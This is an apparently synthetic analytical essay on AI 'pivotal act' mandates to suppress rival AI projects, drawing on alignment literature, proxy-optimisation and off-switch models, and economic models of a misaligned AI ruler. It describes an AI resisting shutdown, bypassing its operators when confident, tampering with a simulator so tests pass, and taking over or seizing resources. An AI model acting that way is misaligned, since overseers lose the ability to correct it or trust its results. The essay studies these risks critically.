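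John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who defends pivotal acts, agreed that melting the GPUs would not be enough, because something would also have to prevent new ones. He suggested, without claiming the idea was realistic, tiny machines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are extremely hard to eradicate. The commenter expected people to get around this by designing chips that didn't meet the machines' definition of a GPU.

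The operators could use a very broad definition, at the risk of destroying the electronics in hospitals and cars. Or the executor could keep updating the definition as people invented new chips, but it would then need continuing authority, a good understanding of new technology and a way to watch everybody who might build it. Its job would no longer end, and its makers could no longer limit its power to what one known task required, which would remove two of the main reasons for preferring a task AI. If the operators discovered a mistake in the definition, machines that nobody can eradicate would also be a serious problem.

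Another commenter, who had worked on hardware and software systems, doubted that even the first attack would succeed. The Stuxnet worm had a single known target, the centrifuges of Iran's nuclear programme, and the commenter estimated that it destroyed perhaps 10 percent of them. An attack on all AI projects would have to reach isolated networks, many different operating systems and spare chips in storage. Building tiny machines would first require special factories. Ordinary components take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, sometimes more than a year, and months or years of redesign would follow. Someone replied that living things already build complex machines from common ingredients, so a clever enough AI might not need the factories.

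Slow preparation would be awkward for the planners, but it would give everyone else months to notice the project and ask questions. Faults in the executor might come to light while others could still stop it. An AI that could skip the preparation would avoid this scrutiny, and it would also be much more dangerous if it was misaligned.

### Replies to the critics

Wentworth thought that Critch had listed the costs of one plan without comparing it to another. He accepted that planning a unilateral act would cause problems, but estimated that a group attempting one would be orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a group trying to get the major governments to act together, even after accounting for everyone's reactions. He pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, although its threat is easier to understand than AI's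 and there is less money to be made from it. A year later he conceded that the world had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities. Critch thought Wentworth was still judging the act as though nobody would have to spend years preparing for it.

Wentworth is right to ask for a comparison, but the chance of carrying out the act is only part of what should be compared, because a subtly misaligned executor might destroy the rivals very efficiently. His analogy has a similar weakness. He imagines a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses, and says that if it worked as advertised, somebody should obviously release it without waiting decades for official approval. One purpose of the approval process is to find out whether such things work as advertised.

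In the debate about MIRI's old plan, the researcher Steven Byrnes also asked for a comparison with the alternatives. As he understood it, MIRI had always argued that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse, so listing the plan's faults could not refute that argument. He expects a large international project to overlook hidden problems too, and to leave a few people in a position to seize power. This is a fair warning against assuming that larger projects are safer, but they would give more people access to the AI and more governments a reason to have it inspected.

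Nate Soares of MIRI accepts the moral objection that a small group should not decide humanity's future. He would prefer a competent worldwide effort, but since there isn't one, he thinks whoever is able to prevent the immediate catastrophe when the time comes should do so, then hand the larger decisions to a process that lets people's moral views develop. He is fairly optimistic about this second stage because any team that got through the first would have shown great competence, and he expects such people to understand why they shouldn't impose their own values.

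His defence is a better answer to worries about human ambition than to worries about a mistake in the AI. A modest, competent team may sincerely intend to hand over power and find that its AI won't cooperate. Success in the first stage would be good evidence that the AI was not trying to kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that it would stand aside afterwards, because nobody would yet have asked it to.

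Christiano disputes that the only choice is between a pivotal act and doom. He argues that aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate the dangers convincingly and take up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Together these could greatly reduce the risk, even if none was pivotal alone. He adds that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He admits that a policy to stop dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its odds are better than those Yudkowsky gives for survival overall.

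Christiano's approach and the distributed effort Critch favours in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* would both keep more external checks in place. Christiano also thinks checking a proposal is nearly always much easier than inventing it, which would help developers who examine one another's AIs.

### Whether stopping rivals is necessary, or enough

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that leaving several developers in the field could be fatal even if all of them solved alignment. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. As more people acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, somebody will eventually order one to hide, build up its intelligence and weapons, and attack. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Decent people would hesitate to attack,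 so the winner may well be one of the worst people with an AGI.

A reader objected that if the first attack can win completely, a pivotal act can't be very difficult. Herd agreed that such an attack and a pivotal act need the same abilities, but replied that the act could still be bloody. He argued that if AI improves slowly, the first AGI won't have tiny machines that melt GPUs. It will have to sabotage other projects through their software and then monitor everybody, which might fail or lead to nuclear war. He thinks a handful of such AIs under different governments could coexist for some time, as nuclear powers have. He concluded after the discussion that the first group with an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act anyway.

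Herd gives a reason for the mandate to cover even careful rivals, but he assumes that alignment works well enough for AIs to do what their owners say. If it does, the executor is less likely to be misaligned, and misuse by its operators becomes the larger worry. If alignment often fails in small ways, an executor acting alone becomes more dangerous too.

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg argues that a team designing a Sovereign might rush to launch it even with nothing to fear from other projects. He imagines a limited AI that works perfectly, copies a team of biologically enhanced people into computers and gives them unlimited time to design the Sovereign. The team has been enhancing itself in stages, and the newest members realise that the latest stage has changed their values. The others can vote to exclude them if they find out.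 The newest members therefore have a reason to push for a quick launch, and they may succeed because they are the cleverest people on the team.

The design they launch might contain a flaw that more time would have revealed. Cederborg mentions a well-known proposal for combining everyone's wishes that gave extra influence to people who value hurting others, a flaw nobody noticed for years. He adds a more ordinary case in which launching a Sovereign requires two thirds of the vote, so a majority that has enough votes now but is shrinking every year has good reason to hurry.

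He offers his elaborate scenario as one example of how time pressure can come from inside the winning group. Soares's optimism depends on people taking their time once the emergency is over. They might rush instead, and a faulty Sovereign would then start work in a world where no one else had anything comparable.

### A break-even calculation

One commenter on Critch's argument agreed that rushing into a pivotal act without being sure of the AI would be very dangerous, but thought the decision called for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This means weighing the chance that your AI is misaligned if you act now against the chance that somebody else builds a misaligned one if you wait. Nobody has reliable figures for either. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the parts of the decision fit together.

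Let *m* be the probability that the executor is misaligned, *c* the probability that checks detect the misalignment if the AI has no mandate, and *k* the probability that they detect it if the AI has one. Let *r* be the probability that rivals would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped them. Suppose *m* = 0.2, *c* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.1.

Without the mandate, the risk from the executor is *m*(1 − *c*) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With it, the risk is *m*(1 − *k*) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The mandate triples the risk from the executor because it disables most of the checks.

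Now suppose that the mandate removes all the risk from rivals, and that the two risks are independent. Without the mandate, the world escapes only if both the executor and the rivals cause no catastrophe, which has probability 0.94 × (1 − *r*). The total risk is therefore 0.06 + 0.94*r*. With the mandate it is 0.18. The mandate pays if

0.18 < 0.06 + 0.94*r*, or *r* > 0.12 / 0.94 ≈ 0.13.

In general, the break-even value is

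*r* = *m*(*c* − *k*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *c*)).

On these figures, the mandate is worthwhile if the probability that rivals would otherwise cause a catastrophe is above about 13 percent. At 2 percent a year, the cumulative risk would pass that level in about seven years. Many people who worry about AI would put the danger higher, which would favour the mandate under these assumptions, but the result changes a good deal if the assumptions change.

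| Change to the invented figures | Rival risk above which the mandate pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.13 |
| The mandate leaves a quarter of the rival risk | 0.16 |
| Without the mandate, nobody runs the executor at all | 0.18 |
| Haste raises *m* to 0.3 under the mandate | 0.22 |
| Without the mandate, other policies halve the rival risk | 0.26 |
| Leftover rival risk, haste and other policies combined | 0.73 |

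In the original calculation, the executor is equally likely to be misaligned with or without the mandate. Critch's point about haste suggests that the chance would be higher with the mandate, as does Yudkowsky's point that the job demands a more dangerous AI. The calculation also compares the mandate with doing nothing about rivals, whereas Christiano expects policy and safety research to have some effect. Finally, it assumes that the mandate works completely, but rebuilt factories and hidden chips might allow some rival development to continue.

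The independence assumption matters less, though it also seems doubtful because laboratories share methods and may make the same mistakes. The break-even value would be 0.12 if the executor and the rivals never caused catastrophes in the same circumstances, and 0.18 if their catastrophes overlapped as much as possible. A more serious problem is that some of the rivals who create the risk *r* also provide the checks in *c*.

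The formula treats every uncaught error as a catastrophe, so a harmless error like Thorstad's green tea would count as a takeover. If only one uncaught error in ten were catastrophic, the break-even value would fall to about 0.01. It also assumes that whoever catches an error can fix it in time, and it counts extinction and permanent rule by a slightly wrong AI as equally bad. Yudkowsky, who would settle for survivors, would presumably prefer the AI's rule and so accept the mandate more readily. The formula leaves out misuse by the operators.

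He would also dispute the value of *c*. He describes losing to a powerful AI as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second, which leaves no time for a competitor or a government to correct anything. If checks catch nothing with or without the mandate, *c* and *k* are both zero, and so is the break-even value. The mandate then removes no protection, and any risk from rivals is enough to justify it, unless the developers could choose not to run the AI at all. The objection that the mandate removes external checks is strongest for errors that do their damage slowly, because outsiders would have had time to catch them.

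## How a small error in the enforcer's goal grows: the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

When an error does its damage slowly, the executor also has time to weaken the outsiders who might have caught it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a machine whose goal leaves out some of what its makers care about. The paper is about AI in general, not mandates, but its model fits an executor with an incomplete goal well.

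### The model

In the model, a human wants to improve the world but has to work through a robot. The state of the world is a list of numbers, called attributes, that each measure something the human values. More of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Resources are finite, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

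The human can't write down everything she values, so she gives the robot a proxy objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until its score is as high as the available resources permit. It is indifferent to the omitted attributes because they don't affect its score.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they score the system on revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes this score, total value rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

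The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its score includes. This would increase the score, so the state couldn't have been final.

This doesn't yet prove that the human is worse off, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives a condition under which they can't. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of a state *s*, and let *G*(*s*) be a constraint function, so that only states with *G*(*s*) ≤ 0 are reachable. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute. The condition is that for every number *u*, the set of states with *G*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*, ignoring the floors, is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely,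 moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either unreachable or bad.

The condition holds if and only if the following is true for any level of value *u*, however low, any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it mentions but omits at least one, and any omitted attribute: if that attribute's floor is low enough, fully optimising the proxy will in the long run bring true value down to *u* or lower. So the theorem guarantees disaster only where an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

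### Twelve units of resource

This example uses invented numbers. A society has twelve units of resource to divide among stopping rival AI projects (A), private life (B) and outsiders' ability to inspect the executor (C). True value is the sum of the square roots of A, B and C, so each extra unit given to any of them adds less than the one before. The executor's score counts only A.

| Stage | A | B | C | True value |
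|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.89 |
| Best division | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Back to the starting value | 6.3 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 5.89 |
| Later | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| End | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

The early improvement is real, because the society was spending too little on stopping rivals. Total value rises as the executor doubles that spending. Anyone evaluating the AI at this stage would find that it had done its job and improved people's lives. The decline that follows is hard to see at first, because moving from four units of A to five lowers true value by less than half a percent.

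Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this pattern with sensitivity, their term for how much true value a small increase in an attribute's resources would add. At the start, the sensitivity of A is about 0.35 and that of B and C about 0.22, so extra resources add more true value in A. At (4, 4, 4) all three are 0.25. Their third theorem says that if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small improvements in the score also improve true value. In this example the guarantee stops holding at (4, 4, 4), but the executor has no reason to stop there.

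The executor also uses up the ability to correct it. By the time true value has fallen back to its starting level, and the operators might have grounds to complain, outside inspection has lost 43 percent of its resources. It could lose them sooner. If the executor takes its first two units entirely from inspection, the division becomes (4, 5, 3) and true value still rises, to 5.97. An executor that counts only A gains equally from taking resources from B or C, unless inspectors interfere with its work, which would give it a reason to take from inspection first.

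### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One remedy in the paper is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to get a robot to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. In the twelve-unit example, all the resources are already in use, so an executor that must keep B and C at five can't do anything, and the society forgoes the improvement to 6.00. The remedy is also hard to combine with a mandate to stop other people's projects, because stopping them affects those people.

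The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the human looks at what has happened and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. If the robot might sacrifice a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the safest choice is to turn it off immediately. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the human can do better by choosing a proxy that includes the attributes she currently cares about most and replacing it before pursuing it starts to do harm. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

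Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. In the example, the executor first balances A against B, reaching (3.5, 3.5, 5), and then A against C, reaching (4.25, 3.5, 4.25). Each step raises the value, and further steps approach (4, 4, 4).

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding version, in which people watch only whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop the AI when they get worse. Even that is hard when the damage comes late or has several possible causes. With the executor, the people watching would also have less and less evidence as inspection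 shrank.

### The off-switch game

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that updating the proxy also requires a robot that doesn't interfere with the update. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action to a human, who then either permits it or switches the robot off.

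The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure whether the action is good for her. A human who always judges correctly permits good actions and stops bad ones, so by waiting the robot gets the benefits without the harms. Let *V* be the value of the action to the human. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is the smaller of two quantities:

Δ = min { E[*V* | *V* > 0] × P(*V* > 0), E[−*V* | *V* < 0] × P(*V* < 0) }.

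The first is the good that the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by going ahead. If the robot thinks going ahead could turn out either good or harmful, Δ is positive and it prefers to wait. If it is certain which will happen, Δ is zero and it gains nothing by asking.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an executor wants to disable a computing cluster. Disabling it is worth +10 if the cluster hides a rival project and −10 if it serves a hospital. An executor that is 60 percent sure the cluster hides a rival project expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from going ahead. If it asks an operator who is always right, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the advantage of asking is 4. The last column below gives the value of asking an operator who makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time.

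| Executor's confidence that it has found a rival | Go ahead | Ask a perfect operator | Ask an operator who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

With these equal stakes, the executor prefers to ask only while it is more likely than the operator to be wrong. At 99 percent confidence, it goes ahead without permission, for what it believes is the operator's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

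A mandate can produce this kind of confidence. When operators tell the executor that stopping rivals comes before everything else, they remove much of its doubt about what they want. If their definition of a rival is too broad and the hospital's cluster fits it, the executor may be 99 percent sure but mistaken, and it will still act on that confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, but also that an agent with too little confidence will be ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem by making the executor doubt everything.

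The mandate can also make the operators worse judges. They learn about hospitals partly from outsiders. If losing outside inspection raises their error rate from 5 to 20 percent, the executor has a reason to bypass them whenever it is more than 80 percent sure, rather than 95 percent. The decline of C in the twelve-unit example therefore weakens the executor's reason to accept correction, even if its confidence stays the same.

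The game leaves out some things that matter for an executor. It covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. An executor with worldwide surveillance has many other sources. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to a human and an AI that each observe things the other doesn't. An executor in that position might mistake a well-founded order to stop for an error by someone who hasn't seen the evidence.

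More fundamentally, the robot in the game is trying to do what the human wants, and an executor whose goal is more of A is not. Pressing the switch therefore gives the executor no information relevant to its goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about such agents. If an agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available, and it prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button to what it expects if someone does, it will reliably prevent people from pressing it. The theorem establishes resistance to shutdown in the situation Thornley describes, which is well short of takeover.

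### When an omission does no harm

The second theorem is weaker than it may sound because, as Neth points out, floors can protect people. If a law that the executor couldn't break reserved three units each for private life and inspection, the allocation would end at (6, 3, 3), with a value of 5.91. That is slightly better than the start, even though the proxy still omits two of the three things that matter. But the law has to bind the executor in practice, and an executor able to overpower the courts and inspectors could take resources below the floors.

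Neth also thinks the compactness condition excludes too much. It rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, but proxies can clearly do harm even when there is such a limit. Value in the twelve-unit example can't fall below zero, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it, though the first does.

He proposes a condition called Actual Balance. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its floor, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor must be worse than the present. If so, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The example meets the condition, because the best division with no inspection is (6, 6, 0), which is worth 4.90, well below the starting value of 5.89. A defender of the mandate should dispute the comparison with the present. If the present is bad enough, or is about to become so, a world with no inspection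 might still be an improvement, since the end state of 3.46 is poor compared with 6.00 but much better than extinction.

The square roots also matter because they assume that each additional rival stopped is a little less useful than the one before. If a single surviving project could kill everyone, the final unit of A might be worth more than all the others, and heavy spending on suppression would be correct. But this wouldn't justify the spending of an executor that is wrong about what counts as a rival, because it would go on spending after the real danger had passed.

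Finally, Neth emphasises that the results concern the long run and don't show how quickly it is reached. The executor might take a week or a century to reach (12, 0, 0), so if its operators retire it after a year, it may never get there.

### Whether trained systems optimise this hard

The robot in the model maximizes its score, but trained AI systems are less exact. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a trained system doesn't fully satisfy even its training objective, which is at best a proxy for what people want. This might soften the problem, because an executor trained on A could keep some ordinary restraint that its score never rewarded. But the inexactness could also leave it with some other wrong goal, as happened to the agent that learned to collect keys.

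In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that most published examples of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. But they worry about more capable systems with fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. A mandate to ensure that no rival AI exists is this kind of objective.

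Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and has to minimise outages while passing regular simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so the tests still pass. A random or incompetent agent couldn't have done this. As in the twelve-unit example, both the safety margin and the means of noticing the error are lost.

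Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on the information about human preferences that an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. The limit is *d*/*p*, where *d* grows as safe outcomes become rarer and *p* is the chance that the agent could bring about the particular outcome that is easiest to achieve. They expect the limit to be astronomical, but it is much smaller with milder figures. It is about 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes), far less than a modern training set, if the safety threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 and *p* is one in a million. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that generalising between similar outcomes is unlikely to overcome the problem, but they consider such generalisation only in a simplified form.

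Experiments with language models show the rise and fall more directly. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then optimise a language model against those predictions. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as the language model moved away from its starting behaviour, true quality first improved and later declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how this pattern depends on the amount of preference data. They treated a large model's judgments as the truth, trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers.

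The highest true quality they reached grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of their formula, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by about 40 percent. They conclude that developers should match the amount of optimisation to the data, because going further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The exact law may not carry over, because they selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the rewards, and no humans supplied the preferences. The scarcity of data is the more worrying problem for an enforcer, since its operators can't rehearse the worldwide suppression of AI.

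*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows with an example how such a fault can escape testing. A system gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but a misleading feature of the rare answer gives it the highest score. Average quality is 0.74 before optimisation and falls to 0.4 if the system always picks the highest-scoring answer. Someone who sampled 20 answers before optimisation would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the bad one.

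Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how strict a test would have to be to exclude every disastrous goal. In one version, the world has a finite number of possible states, none of them perfect, and the test measures how often the AI's valuation differs from the human one. If the test tolerates disagreement about even one state, a catastrophic goal can pass. They imagine an AI controlling two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. With twenty switches, there would be more than a million settings to check. They also find conditions under which a catastrophic goal can respond to every attribute people care about, so including all of those attributes in the AI's goal wouldn't be enough to prevent catastrophe. The proofs establish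 that such goals exist and could pass the test, but not how often training would produce one.

The harm from over-optimisation also depends on how the errors are distributed. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains, if extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors in the score, a very high score usually still means a good outcome. If large errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and further optimisation can do harm. Nobody has measured which case applies to plans for stopping AI projects around the world.

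Marklund and colleagues favour limiting how hard an AI optimises, as do Cross and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a suitably restrained AI can improve on the starting point even when its objective contains very little information about what people want. Cross and colleagues mention "quantilizers", which choose from among the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the best one. An executor could use either kind of restraint if a moderate effort were enough to stop the rivals. In the twelve-unit example, it would stop at four units and leave everyone better off. But Yudkowsky expects no weak act to be enough, and if the job takes eight units, an executor limited to four will leave some rivals running.

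## What rivals do to restrain a misaligned AI: Thompson's economic model

The rivals that a moderate executor leaves running might help keep it moderate. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, studies this possibility in his 2025 paper *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, where he asks when an AI that cares nothing for people would still stop short of taking everything they have. A 2025 post of the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution called the paper a welcome contribution to a thin literature, though not the final word.

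The AI in the paper wants to make paperclips, so it needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson examines this choice in four settings, starting with the one in which people are strongest.

### When people can punish theft

In the opening setting, governments can still fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI gets *S* from an unpunished theft, *E* from trade and −*P* from a punished theft, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. People lose *H* if they leave a theft unpunished, and *C* if they take the zinc back and punish the AI, so they will punish it only if *C* is less than *H*. The AI can work this out in advance, so it trades if *C* is less than *H* and steals otherwise.

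Suppose people would lose 30 from a theft by the AI and 20 from punishing it. Governments would punish the theft, so the AI trades instead. If a mandate gives the AI control of the networks that governments would need to act against it, the loss from punishing a theft might rise to 50, and the same governments would put up with it.

Small thefts are also a problem. It isn't worth spending 20 to punish a theft that costs people 3, even though ten such thefts cost them 30. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. A subtly misaligned executor may well do harm in small amounts. Governments could punish it for the whole series, but someone would first have to notice that the small harms were connected.

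### When people can move to a rival

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that other AIs are just as strong. Each can rob the people in its own territory, but none can rob another AI. People can move part of their production elsewhere. The local AI can "skim" their zinc, taking little enough that they stay, but if it ever seizes all of it, they leave for good. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

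Whether the AI skims depends on its patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit that arrives a period later. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient AI's is close to 1. Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything, *T* what it gets each period by skimming, and *s* what it can still get each period after people have left. Skimming for ever is worth

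*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ),

and seizing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

As an invented example, suppose people produce 100 each period, competition limits the AI's regular take to 10, and an AI that seizes everything gets nothing afterwards. The AI keeps taking 10 only if its discount factor is at least (100 − 10)/100 = 0.9. A less patient AI seizes all 100, and its victims start again under a different AI.

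They benefit from moving only if the new AI takes less from them. Thompson suggests the new AI might want less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing. If all the AIs were equally greedy and impatient, the next one would rob them too.

### When one AI has no rivals

People lose the option of leaving if the AIs collude or if one AI is far stronger than the rest. In those cases, Thompson relies on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) asks why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army Feng defeated. Olson answered that a roving bandit takes everything and moves on, whereas a "stationary bandit" can collect more over the years if he takes only part and leaves people a reason to produce. He also gains by protecting them from other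 thieves. Olson says such a ruler has an "encompassing interest", meaning a stake in the society large enough that he profits when it does, and compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle.

An AI with no rivals could tax people in the same way. If it seized everything, they would have little reason to produce more, so its later takings would fall. The formula is the same as before, but *T* is now a tax people can't escape. Suppose the AI can take 40 a period forever, or 100 once, after which production ends. Taxing is better if 40/(1 − δ) is more than 100, which means δ is more than 0.6.

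| | People keep, if the AI is patient enough | Discount factor needed | If the AI is less patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with rivals | 90 a period | 0.9 | People lose 100 once, then move |
| AI without rivals | 60 a period | 0.6 | People lose everything and production ends |

The monopolist needs less patience to show restraint because it earns more by doing so. An AI with a discount factor of 0.7 would tax people at 40 if it had no rivals, but would seize everything if rivals held it to 10. This is a point in the mandate's favour. However, the people it robbed could recover by moving to a rival. If they then kept 85 a period after some extra costs, they would have kept 255 by the end of the fourth period, compared with 240 under the monopolist. If the monopolist's discount factor turned out to be 0.5, it too would seize everything, and people would have no rival to move to.

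Thompson expects a monopolist AI to be patient. People can back up a digital system, so it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He thinks it might limit its own powers, with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, as some rulers have done to encourage their subjects to invest. That would give it a reason to keep some independent institutions, since few people would invest if nobody could enforce its promise.

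Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient AI that enslaved people would feed them, educate them and treat their illnesses if this increased what it could extract from them over time. It would have no such reason to look after people who would never produce anything.

### When the AI has only one chance to take

In the last setting, an overwhelmingly strong AI has one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. The model comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, and the little that exists isn't worth stealing. If it wants a large amount, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to mine it.

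Let *E* be the AI's gain from trade, *I* its gain from ignoring people and doing something else, and β its discount factor for the wait. The AI pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*, or β ≥ *I*/*E*. If *E* is 20 and *I* is 15, β has to be at least 0.75. If β is lower, the AI leaves people alone at subsistence level.

Human welfare falls over the first three of Thompson's settings but not always in the last, though he describes it as falling with each new one. In the last setting, a patient AI pays people the full price, which is the best outcome they can get in any of the settings. This result depends on an AI that can take whatever it likes being unable to force anyone to work. It also has less bearing on a standing mandate, under which the executor would stay in control for a long time.

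### What is left under a mandate

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. A mandate to suppress rivals makes leaving impossible, and the powers that go with it make punishment harder. That leaves only the AI's patience to prevent the worst outcome, and people have much less control over that than over laws or borders.

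The threshold is harder to meet when periods are longer. If a period is a year, a discount factor of 0.6 means caring 40 percent less about next year than about this one, and almost any long-term planner would meet it. If a period is a decade, it means caring only about 5 percent less with each year. The threshold also rises if there is more to seize. If one seizure brought in 1,000, because it included land and factories, an AI that could otherwise collect 40 in taxes each period would need a discount factor of 0.96.

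Patience also depends on how long the AI expects to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time he has left. Suppose an executor has a discount factor of 0.95 and a chance *q* of losing control each period. It values the next period at 0.95(1 − *q*), which drops below 0.6 once *q* is above about 37 percent. Operators who try to replace a faulty executor could therefore provoke the seizure they want to prevent. A handover date, like the one Goertzel gave his AI nanny, could have the same effect as it approached.

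Some researchers hope to build "myopic" AIs, which care only about the near future and so have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that myopia may backfire by encouraging a powerful AI to acquire resources in especially harmful ways. Both views could be right, because a weak AI with a short horizon has less reason to acquire power, while one that is already strong has less reason to use its power gently. Thompson's warning is more relevant to the executor, which would be strong from the start.

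Thompson concludes that a powerful, misaligned AI doesn't make catastrophe certain, even when it rules alone. A defender of the mandate can welcome this conclusion, because people in the example keep 60 a period, which is far better than being killed by a rival's AI.

A critic can use the same model to show that people lose 30 a period under the mandate compared with having rivals, and are much less protected if the AI proves impatient. Thompson also defines catastrophe more narrowly than takeover, as the AI taking everything. An AI that taxes everyone forever and that nobody can remove has already taken over, so his argument is about how bad life would be after a takeover.

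In Olson's model, an autocrat raises taxes until any further increase would bring in less money, and spends on the public only what pays him back. If he collects a third of any extra income, he stops spending when another dollar would add less than three dollars to national income, even though his subjects would gain from any dollar of spending that added more than a dollar. A ruling majority in a democracy would tax less, because its members also earn a living in the economy they tax.

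### Whether people make anything the AI wants

The monopolist restrains itself only if *T* is larger than *s*, meaning that taxing people brings in more than the AI could get after ruining them. Suppose it could get 50 a period by running the mines itself. The threshold becomes (100 − 40)/(100 − 50) = 1.2, and no discount factor is that high. Even a perfectly patient AI would then get rid of the people, because 50 a period is more than the 40 it would collect in taxes.

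Thompson defends his assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at producing zinc, it might have more valuable work to do, such as designing tiny machines, in which case it would gain by leaving zinc production to people.

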